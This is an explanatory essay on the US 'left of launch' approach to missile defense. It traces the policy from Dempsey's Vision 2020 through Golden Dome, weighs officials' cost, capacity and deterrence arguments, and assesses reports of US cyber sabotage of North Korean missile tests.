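# The US case for "left of launch" cyber operations against missile threats

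## What "left of launch" means and how it entered US policy

"Left of launch" is a US military term for stopping a missile before it leaves the ground. The phrase comes from a timeline of a missile attack that runs from left to right, with launch in the middle. Building the missile, moving it, fueling it and ordering it to fire are on the left, while flight and impact are "right of launch". Bombing a launcher, jamming a radio link and corrupting software all count as left of launch if they happen before liftoff. From 2013 on, US officers and officials publicly argued for more left-of-launch efforts, increasingly including cyber operations, because they doubted that the country could buy enough interceptors to keep pace with the missiles of North Korea, Iran and others.

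An interceptor is a missile that shoots down another missile in flight. The Pentagon calls this active defense. The interceptors that protect US territory are in silos in Alaska and California, and each carries a "kill vehicle" into space that steers into the path of an incoming warhead and destroys it by collision. The Pentagon had 30 of these interceptors in March 2015 and planned to add 14 by the end of 2017, as Brian McKeon, a senior Defense Department official, testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2016 National Defense Authorization Budget Request for Missile Defense Programs* (2015). For shorter-range missiles, the US relies on land-based Patriot and THAAD batteries and on Navy ships with the Aegis radar and missile system.

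Interceptors and bombs are kinetic weapons, which work by physical force. Cyber operations, jamming and similar effects are non-kinetic. US doctrine groups all of these with passive measures such as hardening, dispersal and camouflage under integrated air and missile defense (IAMD). The Pentagon also uses the term "missile defeat" for countering missiles both before and after launch.

The declared aim is partly deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail. Deterrence by punishment, by contrast, threatens retaliation. Admiral James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an attacker should expect to suffer for the attack and still fail, "resulting in pain but no gain", a phrase that gave Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A pain and no gain approach to missile defense* its title.

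### Five cases

The definition covers acts that share little beyond their timing. The table sorts five of them by what the attacker targets and when.

| Case | Target | Timing | Left of launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty parts slipped into a supply chain | The missile, during manufacture | Months or years before any use | Yes |
| Disrupted test launch | A missile in development, or its test equipment | Peacetime, before or during the test | Yes, with respect to a later attack |
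| Bombed launcher | The launcher and the missile on it | Crisis or war, before firing | Yes |
| Missile jammed just after liftoff | The missile's electronics in flight | Seconds after launch | No |
| Severed channel for launch orders | Command and control | Before the order arrives | Yes |

Sabotage of parts and tests happens in peacetime, when nobody is about to fire the weapon at anyone. The attacker gains delay, or doubt among engineers who cannot tell sabotage from bad design. Sabotaging a test also makes the term "left of launch" ambiguous. If interference brings a rocket down ten seconds into a test flight, the interference is right of launch for that test but left of launch for any war in which the country might have used the finished missile.

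Bombing a launcher is different because the attacker has to find it in time and judge what its crew is about to do. Lieutenant General David Mann, who headed the military's joint missile defense command, said at the March 2015 hearing that acting before a launch requires better surveillance and a better reading of "intent". If the US misreads intent, it could strike a country that was not going to fire.

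Jamming a missile after liftoff falls outside the definition of "left of launch", but people regularly include it because it uses the same non-kinetic tools. For example, a Reuters report carried in VOA's *Pentagon Plans Hard Look at Missile Defense Programs* paraphrases Riki Ellison, founder of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, as describing a "left of launch" strategy aimed at the electronic signatures of enemy command and control systems, or at the targeting systems of incoming missiles. The sentence lists the two targets as if they were interchangeable, although an incoming missile has already launched.

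They are not. Nuclear command and control is the people, warning systems and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Severing a channel for launch orders leaves every missile intact and may silence one launcher or a whole force. The same channel may also carry orders to hold fire. A government that loses contact with its nuclear forces cannot easily tell whether someone is trying to stop a single launch or to disarm it altogether, and it may have little time to find out. Bad parts, spoiled tests, bombed launchers and jammed guidance are attacks on missiles; a cut in the chain of nuclear orders is an attack on the state's control over its arsenal. (If the missiles are conventional the danger is smaller, though a country may run both kinds over shared equipment.)

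US military writing tends not to distinguish nuclear command from other kinds. *Seeing 2020* (Weiss, 2014), an article in the Pentagon's journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, lists what a defender might target without making this distinction: the aircraft or missile, its point of origin, or "its guidance or command element".

### Dempsey's *Vision 2020*

The practice of attacking missiles before launch is much older than the phrase "left of launch". British and American bombers attacked German V-1 and V-2 sites in 1943, in a campaign called Operation Crossbow. By 1996, US joint doctrine listed "attack operations", meaning strikes that prevent a missile attack, as one of four pillars of missile defense, alongside active defense, passive defense and the command and intelligence network that connects them. The 2012 edition of the joint manual on air and missile threats stated that the "best missile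 defense strategy is to destroy missiles prior to launch". Karako, Payne and colleagues quote this line in a collection of essays on US missile defense policy and suggest that it may be an oversimplification.

General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed *Joint Integrated Air and Missile Defense: Vision 2020* on December 5, 2013. The idea of hitting missiles on the ground already existed, but the paper gave more weight to non-kinetic weapons and to cost. In Weiss's summary, the joint force should first deter adversaries by convincing them that attack is futile. If that fails, it should prefer "killing the archer", or stopping missiles before launch, to intercepting them in flight, and fall back on active and passive defenses if prevention also fails. Weiss saw the paper as a break with the view that missile defense means only interceptors.

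Dempsey set out six imperatives. Most of them concern sharing intelligence, operating jointly with allies, improving passive defenses, and making commanders aware of what IAMD can do. In the third, on technology, Dempsey asks for "special focus" on closing certain gaps and on "the development of U.S. non-kinetic capabilities". Weiss writes that these could include cyber, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) and electronic attack. He explains that they are of interest because they might turn an enemy's technical sophistication into a weakness, at much lower cost than kinetic options.

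In March 2017 the *New York Times* attributed nearly the same list to Dempsey himself, quoting him as saying that "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack" were becoming important supplements to the traditional ways of deflecting enemy strikes. The newspaper said that Dempsey had "announced the program", meaning a covert US campaign against North Korean missiles, and C4ISRNET's *Joint staff links cyber ops to countering air missile threats* (2017) repeats the passage. That reads a great deal into *Vision 2020*, which Karako and colleagues call aspirational, a statement of goals rather than of existing or even planned capabilities. *Vision 2020* shows that the chairman wanted non-kinetic weapons for missile defense in 2013, but it is poor evidence that anyone was using them.

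Readers could also interpret *Vision 2020* quite differently. *The Aegis Warship* (Morton, 2016) treats it mainly as an argument for linking the sensors and weapons of ships, aircraft and ground batteries, which is right-of-launch work. The Joint Staff's own missile defense office, JIAMDO, still included non-kinetic methods in its requests to industry, listing electronic warfare, directed energy and cyber in a June 2015 briefing.

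Dempsey wrote that offensive action left of launch could wear down part of the threat but "cannot assure complete negation". The policy's founding document thus assumed that some missiles would launch and that interceptors would have to engage them. Later advocates of the approach often leave out this caveat.

### The Greenert–Odierno memo

Eleven months later, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, chief of naval operations, and General Raymond Odierno, Army chief of staff, signed a short memo to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel titled "Adjusting the Ballistic Missile Defense Strategy" and dated November 5, 2014. In it, they complained that their services could not keep up. Dempsey did not sign the memo, which is separate from *Vision 2020*, his guidance to the whole joint force, though later accounts sometimes conflate the two. The trade publication Inside Defense posted the memo on March 6, 2015, according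 to *Missile Defense Cost Rises Amid Concerns* (Reif, 2015).

The memo's first claim is that ballistic missile threats "continue to outpace our active defense systems". There was some confusion over whether this was already true or soon would be. At the hearing in March, Admiral William Gortney, who commanded the defense of North America, said he had high confidence in the current system against current threats. Vice Admiral James Syring, director of the Missile Defense Agency, said North Korea would overmatch the system by 2020 unless Congress paid for a better kill vehicle and a new radar. Both statements were slightly less pessimistic than the memo, but the two men were speaking mostly about defense of the US homeland, while the memo also covered missiles aimed at troops and allies overseas.

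The memo next says that threats exceed the services' capacity to meet the requests of combatant commanders, the officers who run US forces in each region. Reported figures support this. USNI News reported that commanders had requested about 44 missile defense ships a year for fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and wanted 77 for 2016, while the Navy had 33. Mann said that about 60 percent of the land-based Patriot force was already stationed or deployed abroad, and he told the subcommittee's chairman that there were no spare batteries.

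Greenert and Odierno conclude from this that the "present acquisition-based strategy is unsustainable in the current fiscal environment". "Acquisition-based" meant buying more interceptors and more platforms to fire them. The "fiscal environment" referred to the Budget Control Act of 2011, which capped military spending and threatened automatic cuts known as sequestration. Gortney, who had attended the Army-Navy staff talks that produced the memo, told Congress that "unsustainable" referred to the strain on crews and ships as well as to money. Shooting down rockets with rockets was expensive and kept scarce units constantly deployed.

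The last complaint is that the strategy "favors forward deployment of assets in lieu of deterrence-based options". Forward deployment means keeping ships and batteries near possible attackers such as North Korea and Iran. "Deterrence-based options" is vaguer. Gortney said the chiefs wanted a deterrence policy that helped keep missiles "on the rail", kinetic and non-kinetic ways to stop missiles that an enemy still meant to fire, and interception from the first minutes of flight onward. They were therefore asking for a wider range of tools that still included interceptors.

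The two chiefs asked for a Pentagon assessment of the whole strategy and a "holistic approach" that would incorporate "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense". The word "other" implies that left of launch is non-kinetic by nature, although under the older doctrine the standard example of stopping a missile before it flew was bombing its launcher. The memo's wording implicitly narrows the term toward electronic and cyber means, as does much later usage.

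The word "cyber" does not appear in the memo, so any claim that Greenert and Odierno asked for cyberattacks on missiles relies on press accounts. The Reuters report gave "electromagnetic propagation and cyber" (spelling corrected) as examples of the left-of-launch technologies that the chiefs had in mind, and Reif wrote of cyber and electronic warfare weapons. The inference was reasonable, since *Joint Force Quarterly* had published much the same list a few months before. But when Mann explained the memo in open session, his examples of non-kinetic means were "space control assets" and, perhaps later, directed energy.

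### Hagel's reply and the March 2015 hearing

Hagel replied in early February 2015 (February 4 according to Reuters, February 5 according to Reif), shortly before he left office. He wrote that a review by top Pentagon officials the previous fall had found existing missile defense policy sound but had recommended updating a 2011 joint study in time to shape the fiscal year 2017 budget. The update would also cover regional defenses and the worldwide demands on Patriot. He promised to keep looking for "innovative" approaches and urged the two chiefs to take an active part. He gave them their study but rejected their premise that the strategy was failing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *A New Approach to Missile Defense* asked whether the Pentagon bureaucracy would weaken the memo's candid criticism by insisting that the current approach needed only minor changes.

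The strategic forces subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee took up the exchange on March 19. Its chairman, Mike Rogers, a Republican from Alabama, said the memo had left him "deeply troubled" and told the services that missile defense was a "must-have mission". USNI News reported that Hagel's reply had disappointed Rogers, but the committee transcript shows Rogers agreeing with Hagel that the policy was sound. He blamed the spending caps and wanted budget relief.

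Jim Cooper of Tennessee, the senior Democrat, took the memo more seriously as a criticism of strategy. He called it "pretty astonishing" and "kind of a vote of no confidence" from two of the most important people in the military, harsher than anything the committee had said. He also thought it showed some resentment of the Missile Defense Agency as a "resource hog" that took money the services wanted for readiness. McKeon's answer partly supported this view. He said the memo reflected a standing tension between regional commanders, who want forces now, and service chiefs, who need time and money to restore theirs. On this reading, left of launch appealed to Greenert and Odierno partly because it could relieve the demand on their ships and batteries, regardless of how well it worked against missiles.

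Late in the session Rogers asked what alternatives the Army and Navy had in mind and where he could find them in the five-year budget plan. Syring replied that he saw "opportunity" in discussions inside the Pentagon about integrating left- and right-of-launch capability, and Mann talked about allies. Neither named a program or a sum of money, though officials may have said more in the closed session that followed. The Pentagon was asking for over $1.3 billion for directed energy, part of it classified, but the uses Syring described in the open hearing were both right of launch: tracking missiles and intercepting them in the first phase of flight.

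Ellison, a missile defense advocate, made the most pointed objection outside the Pentagon. He told Reuters that relying on left-of-launch methods instead of the ground-based interceptors against North Korea or Iran would entail "preemptive strikes" with possibly grave political and strategic consequences. No member or witness raised this in the open hearing, where they discussed money, ships and the pace of deployments instead.

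Congress nonetheless adopted the vocabulary in a defense authorization act signed on December 23, 2016, which ordered the Pentagon to carry out a Missile Defeat Review by January 2018. According to Karako and colleagues, the review's 2010 predecessor had dealt with ballistic missile defense, whereas the new mandate covered defense both left and right of launch, by kinetic and non-kinetic means. It also required a statement of declaratory policy, meaning what the government would say publicly about using such capabilities.

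## The arguments officials gave

Much of the public case for acting left of launch came from three officials: Gortney in 2015, McKeon in 2016, and General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 2021. They argued that interceptors cost too much, that the US could never buy enough, and that acting before launch gives leaders more chances to stop a missile. Hyten also explained how missile defense helps deter an attack.

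### Cost

In April 2015, a few weeks after the House hearing on the Greenert–Odierno memo, Gortney said the US was on the "wrong side" of the missile defense cost curve because it shot down inexpensive rockets with very expensive ones. According to Defense Daily's *Gortney Says U.S. On 'Wrong Side' Of Ballistic Missile Defense Cost Curve*, he wanted to look at the missiles' entire "kill chain", meaning every step from preparation to impact. At a conference in Huntsville, Alabama, later that year, he said more bluntly that the current approach was unaffordable and "will not work" because the US would never have enough costly interceptors to shoot down every cheap missile, according to Breaking Defense.

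Later figures support his basic arithmetic. At a May 2024 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, put the price of each interceptor in Alaska and California at $80 million to $85 million (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2024). Senator Angus King of Maine, who chaired the hearing, complained that the US was firing $4.3 million missiles at $20,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea, a ratio of 215 to one. At ratios near that, an attacker can exhaust the defender's budget by building more weapons.

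Some officials reject the comparison. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary for space policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the cost of failing to defend the country would be "infinitely greater" than the cost of defending it, according to the Department of War's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (2026). (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Defense Department.) An $80 million interceptor is clearly worth buying if it saves a city, but that doesn't answer Gortney's point that the defender would run out of money before the attacker ran out of missiles.

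A better objection is that officials said what interceptors cost but not what it costs to stop a missile before launch. A cyberattack may be cheap to carry out, but the attacker first has to get into a foreign military's closed systems, stay there undetected and start again whenever the equipment changes. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, said at Huntsville that left of launch required "a rather deep understanding of your adversary" well before a missile reached the pad. That understanding comes from years of intelligence work, which the price of a single operation would not include.

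The cost argument also supports any defense cheaper than an interceptor, even one that works after launch. King preferred directed energy, which he said cost 25 cents a shot, and he was furious that the Missile Defense Agency's budget for it had fallen from $141.5 million in 2018 to $15.6 million in the 2025 request. But Collins told him at a May 2025 hearing that the agency was years away from a laser that could affect an intercontinental missile, and another general there warned that rain and dust weaken the beam.

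### Capacity

The Pentagon's argument about numbers was narrower than Gortney's. McKeon (2016), in *Statement of Brian P. McKeon*, told a Senate subcommittee that the US could not buy enough interceptors "to rely purely on missile defense" for the duration of a regional conflict. It would have to protect its most valuable assets and use its other capabilities against the rest of the threat. He said left-of-launch tools would "reduce the burden" on interceptors, but he did not mention cyber operations. He also did not extend the argument to US territory, which he said existing and planned interceptors would protect against North Korean missiles and any that Iran might develop.

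The shortage he described has persisted. Hyten said in 2021 that there were "never enough" Patriots, and Collins told senators in April 2026 that the US had built up a "capacity debt" by running its production lines below what commanders needed. It is less clear how much left of launch operations would ease the shortage.

Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has ten missiles, the defender fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of hitting. A missile survives both shots a quarter of the time, so an average of 2.5 missiles get past the 20 interceptors. Now suppose a cyber operation stops three of the missiles before launch, and the defender knows this before firing.

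| Situation | Missiles launched | Interceptors fired | Average number getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action before launch | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Three stopped, two interceptors per remaining missile | 7 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Three stopped, all interceptors fired | 7 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Cyber operation fails, defender bought only 14 | 10 | 14 | 4.0 |

(In the third row, six of the seven missiles face three interceptors and one faces two. In the last, four missiles face two interceptors and six face only one.)

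The second row shows the best case for McKeon's argument, in which the defender needs fewer interceptors and fewer missiles get through. But the defender has to buy interceptors years before finding out whether the cyber operation works. A planner who cannot count on it must still buy all 20, so the operation may save lives without saving any money on interceptors.

If the operation in this example stops either three missiles or none, it must succeed at least two-thirds of the time for a defender with 14 interceptors to do as well on average as one with 20 and no cyber capability. Even then, the defender does worse when the operation fails, with four missiles getting through instead of 2.5. Few planners would accept that risk if the missiles were nuclear.

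It is also harder to be confident that a cyber operation will work than that an interceptor will. The Missile Defense Agency can fire an interceptor at a test target, as it did in December 2023. A cyber unit can rehearse on a copy of the enemy's equipment, but it cannot be sure that the copy is accurate or that the enemy has not since changed a setting. Some interceptor figures are also secret. At a 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Collins told King that the number of interceptors the US expected to fire at one North Korean missile was classified.

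### More chances and more options

McKeon also claimed that left-of-launch capabilities would give US leaders "additional tools and opportunities to defeat missiles", and that combining them with interceptors would be more resilient than relying on interceptors alone. Hyten made the same point more strongly at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Missile Defense and Defeat* quotes him as saying, "The best place to defeat a missile is before it launches." He wanted planners to start there and then work through each phase of flight in order.

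Hyten's first example was attacking the missile directly on the ground. His second was denying the missile its targeting system, since a missile that goes to the wrong place fails its mission. He did not say how the US would do that, and added that left of launch was "a little bit tricky" to discuss in an unclassified session.

The best argument for including cyber operations is that they add a layer of defense, which helps even if it works only some of the time. If action before launch stops 30 percent of missiles and each of two interceptors misses half the time, 17.5 percent of missiles get through (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 25 percent for the interceptors alone. The layers also tend to fail for different reasons, since a well-guarded launch computer can block a cyber operation but not an interceptor, and decoys work only against interceptors.

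The word "options" is a poor fit for action before launch, which forces a decision before the other side has fired. Missile defenses, by contrast, give the president "time and space" to decide how to respond, as Andrea Yaffe, then a senior Pentagon space policy official, told senators in May 2025. Haney thought that by the time a missile was going upright with a target in its system, "we're a bit late to the problem". Acting earlier gives the US a better chance of stopping the missile but makes it harder to judge intent, the problem Mann raised in 2015.

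The missiles are also hard to find. At the May 2024 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas said the easiest defense might be to "just blow them up on the ground", in warehouses or on assembly lines, then conceded that the US could not necessarily locate them all in Yemen. A cyber operation might avoid this problem if many launchers share the same software or communications. But it would require access gained long before the crisis, through peacetime intrusions that carry their own legal and escalation risks.

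### Deterrence by denial

Hyten traced his account of deterrence to the theorists of the 1960s and 1970s, including Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and Henry Kissinger. He said its elements, which he summed up as "offense, defense, and communications", had not changed in half a century. He said the US must be able to impose costs on an attacker, which its nuclear forces do at the strategic level. It must also be able to deny the attacker any benefit, "and that is missile defense", and it must communicate both abilities credibly.

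Hyten was applying deterrence by denial to missile defense, with interceptors as his examples. He said a Patriot battery around a site deters an adversary because the adversary doubts that its weapons will be fully effective. He said the same of THAAD and of the interceptors in Alaska and California, provided that they work and the adversary understands this. He did not claim that a secret way of disabling missiles would deter anyone.

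The argument probably does not carry over to cyber operations. An adversary can see a Patriot battery and read about its record, but that knowledge doesn't disable the battery. The adversary still has to spend money on more missiles or better decoys to get past it. A cyber capability usually depends on a flaw that the target has not noticed. To prove to North Korean officers that it can stop their missiles, the US would have to show them something about how, and they could then look for the flaw and fix it. If the US shows them nothing, they have little reason to believe that it has the capability.

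Supporters could reply that deterrence requires only doubt. Yaffe described denial in roughly these terms, saying that missile defenses introduce "uncertainty and complexity" into an adversary's planning. A leader who suspects that an unknown fraction of his missiles won't fly might well hesitate. But a vague warning also gives his engineers reason to check their software, guard their suppliers and add manual backups, all of which make a real capability less likely to work. He could also build more missiles. A secret cyber capability therefore makes more sense as a way to limit an attack than as a way to deter one. Hyten separated the two jobs, describing the military's mission as "deter and, if necessary, defeat".

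General Michael Guetlein, who runs the current US missile defense program, has faced a milder version of the same problem. He told a panel that deterrence requires "credible capabilities" but refused to describe his program's architecture because adversaries might be listening, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defending the Homeland* (2025). Secrecy is less of a problem for him than it would be for a cyber planner, because he can eventually test interceptors publicly without revealing how to beat them.

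Even visible defenses may do little to stop an attack by a large nuclear power. King told Yaffe that he was "a great believer in deterrence" but doubted that the US could stop a substantial attack by Russia or China. She replied with the more modest aim of sending them a message that they "may not achieve their objectives" and putting the burden of escalation on them.

### Golden Dome, cyber, and the move to Russia and China

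Officials were still citing cyber operations in 2024. John Hill, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for space and missile defense, said at the May hearing that the Pentagon was putting more emphasis on non-kinetic capabilities, "including options in directed energy, electronic warfare, and cyber". He said these expanded both left- and right-of-launch options. Hill presented a $28.4 billion request for missile defense and defeat, but the main investments he listed were interceptors, warning satellites, hypersonic defenses and the defense of Guam. He gave no cost figure for the cyber work. Senators' questions about cyber concerned attacks on US systems.

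On January 27, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the secretary of defense to plan for capabilities "to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase", the first minutes of flight, while the engines burn. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), began the program now called Golden Dome, a layered missile shield for the whole country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025) shortened the instruction to defeating "salvoes prior to launch". A separate item in the order called for non-kinetic capabilities to "augment" kinetic ones. The order does not mention cyber or link the two items. Both could be satisfied without cyber operations, the first by bombing a launcher and the second by a laser that burns through a missile's guidance system in flight.

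In public, Golden Dome's leaders have talked mostly about interceptors. In December 2025 Guetlein complained, much as Gortney had ten years earlier, that US interceptors were excellent, very expensive and too few. His remedy, unlike Gortney's, was a large number of cheap interceptors, including some in orbit. In March 2026 Guillot, who holds Gortney's old command, described Golden Dome as a system of sensors and interceptors (*Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, 2026). He also gave a kinetic example of stopping missiles long before launch. He wrote that US military operations had destroyed Iran's space-launch program and so had probably removed its best route to a missile that could reach the US.

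Guetlein came closest to the older case at the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing on April 27, 2026. King asked him what the defense would be against missiles from China and whether it would be kinetic. Guetlein first mentioned kinetics, then said, "We are talking about non-kinetics. We are talking about left-of-launch." He added directed energy and declined to go into specifics. He did not name offensive cyber operations, though "non-kinetic" may well still include cyberattacks on missiles, as it did for Hill. Cyber came up later in the hearing as a danger to Golden Dome itself, because an enemy might try to penetrate its network of sensors and weapons.

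His answer extended left of launch to China, and the policy behind it also covers Russia. Hyten had already discussed both countries' missiles in 2021, mainly as regional threats, and said the national system was focused on North Korea. Trump went further and ordered a defense of US territory against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The order doesn't name any country, but Yaffe and Berkowitz both cited Russia and China when they defended the program.

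The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system that could fulfill the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with Guetlein's figure of $185 billion over ten, according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). In September Guetlein said the program would prioritize defense against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation" attacks, surprise strikes on the country's leaders. He plans to finish a first stage by 2028 with existing technology and a second by 2035.

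The cost and capacity arguments for acting before launch are stronger against Russia and China than against North Korea, because no plausible number of interceptors would be enough to stop arsenals that large. But a cyber operation would have to disable far more missiles to make a difference, and the most efficient way to do that would be to attack the systems they share, including nuclear command and control.

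## What was reported against North Korea and Iran, and whether it worked

In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported that the US had spent three years trying to sabotage North Korean missile tests. The *Anchorage Daily News* also ran their investigation, as *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program*. They wrote that President Barack Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes, hoping to spoil test launches in their opening seconds. He had concluded that traditional missile defense, which had cost $300 billion since the Eisenhower era, had failed in its core purpose of protecting the continental United States. The interceptors in Alaska and California had failed 56 percent of their flight tests, even though conditions were near-perfect.

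Physical sabotage came earlier. President George W. Bush, who announced those interceptors in late 2002, also accelerated programs to plant defects in parts bound for North Korean missiles. The US had used the same technique against Iran for years. A North Korean missile that blew up in 2016 might therefore have failed because of a cyberattack, a sabotaged part, or an ordinary mistake.

### Who confirmed what

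Sanger and Broad relied on interviews with Obama and Trump administration officials and on public records. The *Times* withheld details that might have helped North Korea defeat the operations, after discussions with the office of the director of national intelligence and later with Trump's national security team. The article doesn't identify any test that the US caused to fail.

Nobody in government confirmed the strikes on the record. When CBS asked Trump that spring whether the US was involved in the latest failures, he said, "I'd rather not discuss it," and suggested that the missiles might just not be very good. Some commentators took this as a hint, but Keller (2017), in *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?*, called that reading thin. Keller also found a more informative public document, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2017,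 which credited a program called Nimble Fire with expanding its potential for "electronic attack" and "offensive cyber operations". That suggests the military was developing such capabilities, but not that it had used them on North Korea.

Sanger and Broad returned to the subject in November 2017, in a story the Anchorage Daily News ran as *U.S. experiments with new ways to down North Korean missiles*. The Trump administration had asked Congress for $4 billion in emergency money to deal with North Korea, including hundreds of millions for "disruption/defeat". Several unnamed officials confirmed that "disruption" included another, more sophisticated attempt at the kind of strikes Obama had ordered. Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, spoke on the record of "an all-out effort", but he was describing the whole response to North Korea.

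The evidence that a campaign existed is fairly good, since it comes from officials of two administrations and fits the budget documents, but the evidence that it brought missiles down is much weaker. In March the reporters wrote that "by most accounts" the program had made the failures worse, and that the evidence was "in the numbers". By November they were describing "mixed results" and said it was never clear how much of the failure rate came from cyberattacks, supply-chain sabotage or North Korea's own manufacturing errors.

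### The Musudan's record

The main number was the 88 percent failure rate of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile that North Korea based on the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile from the 1960s. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)* lists eight launches, all in 2016, and seven of them failed. That is 87.5 percent, so the figure is right if all eight missiles were Musudans. US Strategic Command and most analysts thought the last two, launched in October, were Musudans, but some suspected an intercontinental missile. Without those two, five of six launches failed.

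Whether that is suspicious depends on how often such a missile would fail without interference. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* contrasted the 88 percent failure rate with 13 percent for Russians using the same type of missile. The table shows the chance of a record at least as bad as the Musudan's for several underlying failure rates, assuming the launches are independent.

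| Underlying failure rate | Seven or more failures in eight | Five or more failures in six |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (the Russian figure) | About 1 in 225,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 70% | 26% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% |

The Musudan differed too much from the R-27 for 13 percent to be the right baseline, which makes sabotage easier to doubt. Its builders had lengthened the Soviet design and put it on a truck, where it faced much rougher handling than in a submarine's launch tube. Simulations in *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016), published by 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, indicated that the added length made the missile less stable and probably much less reliable. According to CSIS, North Korea had also deployed it in the early 2000s without flight testing, so the 2016 launches were the first real trial of a missile already in service.

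Early American rockets are a better comparison. Five of the first seven Atlas intercontinental missile flights failed, or about 70 percent, including the first, which tumbled and exploded at 10,000 feet. The Musudan's record is unremarkable by that standard.

The launches weren't independent, either. In June 2016, nine months before the *Times* investigation, the missile analyst John Schilling wrote in 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) that North Korea was repeating failed tests with no more than a month for troubleshooting, which would "almost guarantee repeated failure". If the same uncorrected fault causes several missiles in a row to fail, a long run of failures is more likely than the table implies. The reporters also began their inquiry because failures were soaring, then cited the missile with the most striking record, even though one of several new designs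 is likely to do badly by chance.

The record is still some evidence for sabotage, but how much depends mostly on the failure rate without sabotage, which nobody knows. Suppose successful sabotage would raise the failure rate to 90 percent. Exactly seven failures in eight would then be about twice as likely as at a normal rate of 70 percent, and about 12 times as likely as at 50 percent. Someone who initially gave sabotage a one-in-ten chance would raise that to about 18 percent in the first case and 58 percent in the second.

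### The skeptics' explanations

In *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017), Markus Schiller, a rocket engineer, and Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, doubted that there was much to hack. They pointed out that North Korea's Scud and Nodong missiles use mechanical guidance systems descended from the German V-2's, which contain no software. The same was probably true of the Musudan if it kept the R-27's original guidance. Even if the guidance was modern, they doubted that the US knew which software it ran or could get to it. They also wondered whether someone had leaked the story to influence Trump's policy review or to provoke purges in North Korea's missile program.

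Their argument is strong against the idea that a hacker could take over a missile's guidance, but it doesn't rule out sabotage through bad parts, such as a valve that fails without any software involved, or interference with the factories and computers that a missile program uses on the ground. Schilling thought those were the more plausible targets. But he argued in 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017) that such attacks would not make missiles explode on the pad, partly because a saboteur would not want North Korean engineers to see what went wrong. He expected less visible signs, such as a ground-test program that dragged on for years. North Korea showed a mock-up of its KN-08 intercontinental missile in 2012 and had no successful ground test until 2016. Schilling said this might not have been a cyberattack but was "at least what a cyberattack would look like".

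The spectacular failures that made the campaign look successful are poor evidence that it worked. The best evidence would be delays, but outsiders can't tell delays caused by sabotage from slow engineering. That reasoning also fits poorly with the *Times* account, in which Obama's officials were aiming at the first seconds of flight.

In *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (Foreign Policy, 2017), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis counted 66 North Korean missile launches since the start of 2014, of which 51 had succeeded. Twelve of the 15 failures involved four new systems, while the older Scuds and Nodongs, which North Korea planned to use against US forces in South Korea and Japan, worked well. He added that nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone, later nicknamed "Old Reliable", had failed.

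The overall success rate is less damaging than Lewis made it sound. A campaign to stop North Korea from developing longer-range missiles would not target old Scuds, and both sabotage and ordinary development would produce failures among new designs. But his count does show that the reported campaign offered little protection against a war in the region, since most of the missiles North Korea would have fired at US bases still flew.

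### Delay, and North Korea's missiles in 2026

Advocates could answer that the attacks never needed to stop every missile. William Perry, defense secretary under President Bill Clinton, said that disrupting tests would be "a pretty effective way of stopping their ICBM [intercontinental ballistic missile] program". In early 2017, supporters told Sanger and Broad that the attacks had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to threaten US cities with nuclear weapons.

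Later tests undercut that claim. In July 2017, four months after the investigation appeared, North Korea launched the Hwasong-14, its first successful ICBM, which could in theory reach parts of the US mainland, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea could have 50 long-range missiles by 2035* (2025). The larger Hwasong-15 followed within months. Sanger and Broad reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered a change in design after the Musudan's failures and that later tests went far better. Sabotage may have delayed the Musudan and still hastened North Korea's move to a better missile. Nobody can say how much time the US gained, if any, without knowing when the program would have succeeded undisturbed.

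A delay is also more useful if a government can do something with the time. Schilling thought cyberattacks might cause a delay of a few years at most. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Kim has repeatedly rejected negotiations on giving up his weapons since the last US–North Korean talks broke down in 2019.

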